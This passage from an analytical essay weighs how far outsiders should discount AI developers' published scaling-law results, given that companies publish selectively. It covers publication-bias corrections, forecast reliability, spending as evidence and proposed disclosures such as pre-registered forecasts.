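| Publish nothing, whatever the result | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

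In the second row, for example, a clean ladder has probability 0.9 if the trend holds, and the company leaves half of those unpublished, for a probability of 0.45. Adding the 0.1 for unclean ladders, which it never publishes, gives a 0.55 probability that nothing is published.

The first row is close to the unravelling result, in which staying silent nearly amounts to admitting a bad result. The last row fits a company whose reasons for secrecy have nothing to do with the result. Pachocki's stated concern about showing competitors where OpenAI stands is such a reason, since it applies to good and bad losses alike. OpenAI kept quiet through its flat stretch, but Anthropic kept quiet while its loss was falling, so the third row seems roughly right for the leading companies.

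Belief after silence is also closer to 0.5 when the reader is unsure whether the company trained a ladder. If there is an even chance that it did, and it follows the policy in the second row, belief after silence is again 0.46. Silence therefore deserves a real penalty when everyone knows the run took place, but very little when the run is hypothetical.

### A formal correction for missing results

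Statisticians can improve on a manual discount by modeling the underlying trend together with the selection of which results get published. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, did this for studies that use machine learning to diagnose brain disorders. In that literature, studies with larger samples tend to report lower accuracy, although a model trained on more data should do at least as well. They suspected that researchers overfit small test sets by reusing them while tuning their models, and that teams with poor results don't publish.

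Their model starts from a learning curve, which is a scaling law for accuracy:

$$y_n = A + \alpha n^{\beta} + w_n$$

Here $n$ is the sample size and $A$ is the accuracy that models would approach with unlimited data. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are negative, so the middle term is a shortfall that shrinks as $n$ grows. The last term, $w_n$, is random error. Its average is $\zeta/\sqrt{n}$, which represents overfitting to the test set, and its standard deviation is $\sigma_n = c/\sqrt{n}$. A team publishes only if $y_n$ clears a bar, $\gamma_n$. The average published accuracy is then

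$$A + \alpha n^{\beta} + \frac{\zeta}{\sqrt{n}} + \sigma_n \psi_n$$

where $\psi_n$ is how far the results that clear the bar sit above the average of all results, in standard deviations.

With the constants from their first simulation ($A = 0.78$, $\alpha = -1.24$, $\beta = -0.76$, $\zeta = 0.45$ and $c = 0.5$), this can reverse a trend. The assumed bar in the table is 80 percent accuracy for small studies and 75 percent for large ones.

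| | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 74.3% | 77.3% |
| Added by overfitting | 4.5 points | 1.4 points |
| Added by the publication bar | 4.8 points | under 0.1 |
| Average published accuracy | 83.6% | 78.8% |

True accuracy rises by 3 points with more data, while published accuracy falls by almost 5. The correction works backward from the last row:

1. At each sample size, take the average and the spread of the published accuracies. A bar cuts off the lower tail, so the spread is narrower than it would be without one.
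2. Estimate the bar from the lowest accuracy that anyone published at about that size.
3. Search for the five constants whose predicted averages and spreads best match the published ones.
4. Drop the overfitting and selection terms. What is left, $A + \alpha n^{\beta}$, is the corrected curve.
5. Repeat on 10,000 random resamples of the published results to get confidence intervals.

In simulations, the corrected curve came close to the true one. For real studies the true curve is unknown, so Saidi and colleagues compared the corrected limits with the results of large later studies. For diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, the corrected limit was 88 percent (84 to 96), and a later study of 85,721 samples reported 91 percent. For schizophrenia, the limit was 73 percent (70 to 81), and a later study of 1,100 reported 80 percent. For autism, the limit was 87 percent (80 to 93), but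 a later study of 1,026 reported only 75 percent. Saidi and colleagues suggest that the autism model had room to improve, but it is just as possible that the correction removed too little.

Scaling data doesn't yet meet the requirements of this method. The method requires many independent results at each size, but a typical ladder has one run per size from one team. The results must all measure the same quantity, so OpenAI's loss on its own code can't be pooled with Anthropic's loss on something else. The noise must also shrink with size in a known way. But loss has so little noise that a publication threshold would mostly filter recipes by how good they really are, and nobody knows how recipe quality is distributed.

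Saidi and colleagues assume that the bar for publication drops as studies grow, because researchers tend to publish large studies whatever the results. A company has more to lose from a disappointing large run than from a small one, so its bar could rise with size.

The most serious problem is the learning curve in step 3, which assumes that one power law covers every size. That assumption is reasonable for brain scans, but in scaling research it is what the outsider wants to test. If every company had hidden its runs beyond some bend in the curve, the correction would draw a smooth curve past it. The correction might still be useful for test scores, where noise is larger and many developers report results on the same exam.

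### Four kinds of claim, from the least discounted to the most

**The slope inside the tested range** needs the smallest discount. Other labs can train models of the same sizes, the noise is low, and a missing run in the middle of the range rarely changes much. *Meta Models* (2026) gives a sense of how regular results in this range are. It used a machine-learning method on 81 runs from Delphi, the open scaling study, to predict the runs at each compute budget from the runs at the others. The average error was 0.0044 nats, while each tenfold step in the earlier example lowered company X's loss by at least 0.10. A reader can take such a slope nearly at face value, provided the paper explains how it counted parameters and compute.

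A recipe's advantage over another recipe needs more caution, partly because luck contributes to the measured lead. Suppose the true losses of the recipes a lab tries have a standard deviation of 0.05, and the noise between runs has a standard deviation of 0.02. Then about 86 percent of a recipe's measured lead over the average recipe is real. If the true losses vary no more than the noise does, at most half of the lead is real.

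A bigger part of the discount comes from choices about the comparison. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company's recipe needs less than a tenth of the compute of leading open models. Magic measured loss on private code, recent research papers and mathematics problems, using bits per byte, a unit that does not depend on the tokenizer. Its charts show an advantage of 15 to 127 times over four rival models. Against Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra alone, the advantage was 47 times on code and 15 times on mathematics. To Magic's credit, its headline figure is lower than any of these, but the spread shows how much a company could raise its reported advantage by choosing one text and one rival.

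These multiples are also sensitive to small errors in loss. On Magic's code chart, a tenfold increase in compute lowered loss by 0.020 between the second and third runs and by 0.008 between the third and fourth. An error of 0.002 would change the implied multiple by about a quarter on the steeper stretch and by nearly 80 percent on the flatter one. The rivals may also not have been trying to reach a given loss with as little training compute as possible. Marin's *About Delphi* points out that a smaller model with extra training can be the better choice if many people will use it, but such a model looks inefficient on a chart of training compute.

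An advantage may also not survive at larger sizes, and recipes can have little margin for error. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes a design that looked fine in small tests at Marin. Raising one learning rate by 20 percent increased the largest gradient spikes, which are sudden jumps in the size of the training updates, from about 6 times the median to about 60 times. Marin looked for this problem and published it, whereas most companies would have fixed the setting and announced only the recipe.

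An extrapolation deserves a heavier discount, because it concerns runs that nobody has seen. According to *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, the error from an uncertain exponent grows with the logarithm of the distance from the scaling ladder. If the exponent could be off by 0.03, the predicted gap above the floor could be off by about 7 percent at ten times the compute and 15 percent at a hundred times. These errors are modest, but the estimates hold only if the floor is known and the curve keeps its form.

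How well small runs predict large ones depends heavily on the formula. *Skaling* (2026) fitted several formulas to the cheap runs of an earlier scaling study called Farseer and predicted 112 expensive ones. Its own formula missed by 0.6 percent on average, while Hoffmann and colleagues' formula missed by almost four times as much. *Meta Models* found a wider gap on Delphi's seven larger runs. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, fitted to the 81 smaller runs, was off by 0.149 nats on average, which is more than company X gained from its last tenfold step. The Delphi team's own forecast was off by 0.018, and the machine-learning method by 0.009. The Delphi team's result is more impressive because the team made its forecast before the runs, whereas *Meta Models* compared methods after the answers were public.

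Mlodozeniec and Frei found that equally good fits can disagree about compute by a factor of 14 or more, which is another reason for caution. Magic's charts also give reason for caution. The company labels its four runs by powers of ten, from 10²¹ to 10²⁴ operations. On all three kinds of text, going from the third run to the fourth lowered loss by less than half as much as going from the second to the third. The labels are probably rounded, so the steps may not be equal, but I'd want one more run before trusting the dashed line Magic draws beyond the largest.

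**A forecast of capabilities** comes last. Such forecasts usually predict loss or a similar smooth measure from compute, then predict a test score from that measure. An error in the first step can grow in the second. Suppose a test score climbs from 10 to 90 percent along an S-shaped curve while loss falls by 0.1 nats. If the predicted score is 50 percent, a loss error of up to 0.018 nats in either direction, the size of the Delphi team's average error, would put the true score anywhere from 31 to 69 percent.

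The Marin team used this two-step method to forecast Delphi's test scores, and *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tested it again as a baseline on the same Delphi compute budgets. The second step, from the smooth measure to the score, fitted well. The first step became inaccurate once enough of the larger models were left out, and it was less regular for other model families, which had gone through further training after pretraining. One version also assumes access to models that already score higher than the planned model will, and a company at the frontier has no such models.

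Krajewski et al. (2026), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics*, predicted test accuracy for models with up to 6.7 times the training budget of those used in the fit, and released all their losses and scores. Their method fits a simple power law to the logarithm of accuracy, holding the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed. This is real progress, but the extrapolation is much shorter than Delphi's 300-fold extrapolation for loss. Forecasts for commercial models also have to account for gains that don't change loss, such as those from reinforcement learning. Gains of this kind made up about half of the progress Ivanov measured in open models.

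### Whether spending counts as evidence

The main objection to discounting published scaling results is that companies also act on their unpublished ones. A company knows the results of every scaling ladder it has trained, including those it withheld, when it decides whether to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on the next run. A decision to go ahead therefore gives outsiders evidence that selective publication could not fake.

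People who pay for a training run have good reason to want an honest forecast of its results. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) notes that pretraining costs so much that developers need to predict the result before starting the largest run. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a framework for making pretraining decisions based on how designs scale. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) notes that Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei both credited scaling laws with the enormous growth of AI systems. According to Dial, Marin, which had donated chips and a December deadline, turned down designs that strayed far from its earlier successful runs unless they offered a large benefit.

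How much this should move a reader depends on what a company with a failing trend would do. Go back to the reader at 0.55, who has seen the best of five ladders. Suppose a company funds the next large run with probability 0.9 if the trend will hold and 0.3 if it won't. Seeing the money spent would then raise belief to 0.78, more than undoing the damage from the hidden ladders. (This treats the spending decision as evidence separate from the published ladder. If the company relied mostly on that same ladder, the reader would be counting it twice.)

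But 0.3 is too low. A company whose rivals are building larger models may feel it has to follow, and one that has raised money on a promise of scale will find it hard to explain a pause. The chips also have other uses, such as serving customers and reinforcement learning. If a company with a failing trend has a 70 percent chance of spending anyway, the reader's estimate only reaches 0.61.

A company may also pay for a large training run without believing that the scaling trend will probably hold. Epoch AI's middle estimate of the cost of GPT-4.5's training run was about $390 million. If success were worth $4 billion to the company, the run would be worth trying at any chance of success above 10 percent. Companies have also bet confidently on curves that were wrong, as OpenAI did when it followed Kaplan and colleagues' advice in sizing GPT-3.

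A company's decision not to fund a run is more informative than a decision to fund one, because competition pushes companies to spend. With the same numbers, a company that declined to fund the run would lower the reader's belief from 0.55 to 0.29. GPT-5's smaller training budget is a poor test of this, because OpenAI had other reasons for it. The objection is good enough to rule out the idea that companies publish curves they privately know to be worthless, but an outsider can't use it to work out how much to discount a particular forecast.

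### The disclosures that would help most

Publicly registering a forecast before a large run begins would do more than anything else to reduce how far outsiders should discount extrapolations. The company could no longer choose the fit after seeing the result, and a large run costs too much to repeat until the result matches the forecast. A failure to report would also be informative, since everyone would know there was a result to report.

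Marin shows that registering scaling predictions publicly is practical. It reports that its Delphi forecast, made from runs with 300 times less compute, came within 0.2 percent of the final loss of the largest Delphi run. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reports that a later 129-billion-parameter run finished within 1 percent of its registered loss. A 67-billion-parameter run also came within 1 percent of its target. For its largest model, with 535 billion parameters, Marin put the architecture, data and predicted loss on a public page and streamed the training live. That run finished on 5 November 2026.

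That run also shows what a registration has to specify. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) calls the forecast "a lower bound on performance", because the team planned to keep improving the model during training, and the data mixture did change partway through. If a model beats its forecast after such changes, readers can't tell whether the scaling law was right or the improvements made up for an error. A registration should therefore name the test text, the margin that counts as a hit, and what happens to the forecast if the recipe changes. Marin's good record is also partly due to caution, since it chose designs that it expected to scale predictably. A company trying something bolder would miss more often, but its misses would be more useful to everyone else.

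Fixing the rules for excluding runs in advance would do the most to make claims about slopes and recipes credible. In the ladder example, such rules would lower the 0.3 chance that a failing trend still looks clean, because part of that chance comes from someone dropping the run that missed. Suppose strict rules cut it to 0.1, and also cut to 0.8 the chance of a clean ladder when the trend holds, because genuine outliers stay in. One published clean ladder would then raise belief in the trend to 0.89 instead of 0.75. A usable rule might allow dropping a run only for a hardware fault recorded at the time, and require every dropped run to be shown in an appendix. Marin already keeps the records this would need. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes a system that logs the settings, code version, dataset and results of each step.

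The third disclosure is a count of runs, which would let a reader of the example decide whether to believe 0.75 or 0.55. The count would have to include every run, however small, that a company trained to fit or test a scaling law, because a whole ladder can cost less than 1 percent as much as the model it predicts. Publishing the results too would be far better, but the number alone gives competitors almost nothing to copy.

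Publishing a forecast tells rivals where a company expects to be. A company could avoid this by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of its forecast before the run and the forecast itself afterward. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the forecast, but it will no longer match if the company changes the forecast. The company could still publish twenty fingerprints and reveal only the forecast that came true, so the scheme works only if the company also discloses how many fingerprints it has published.
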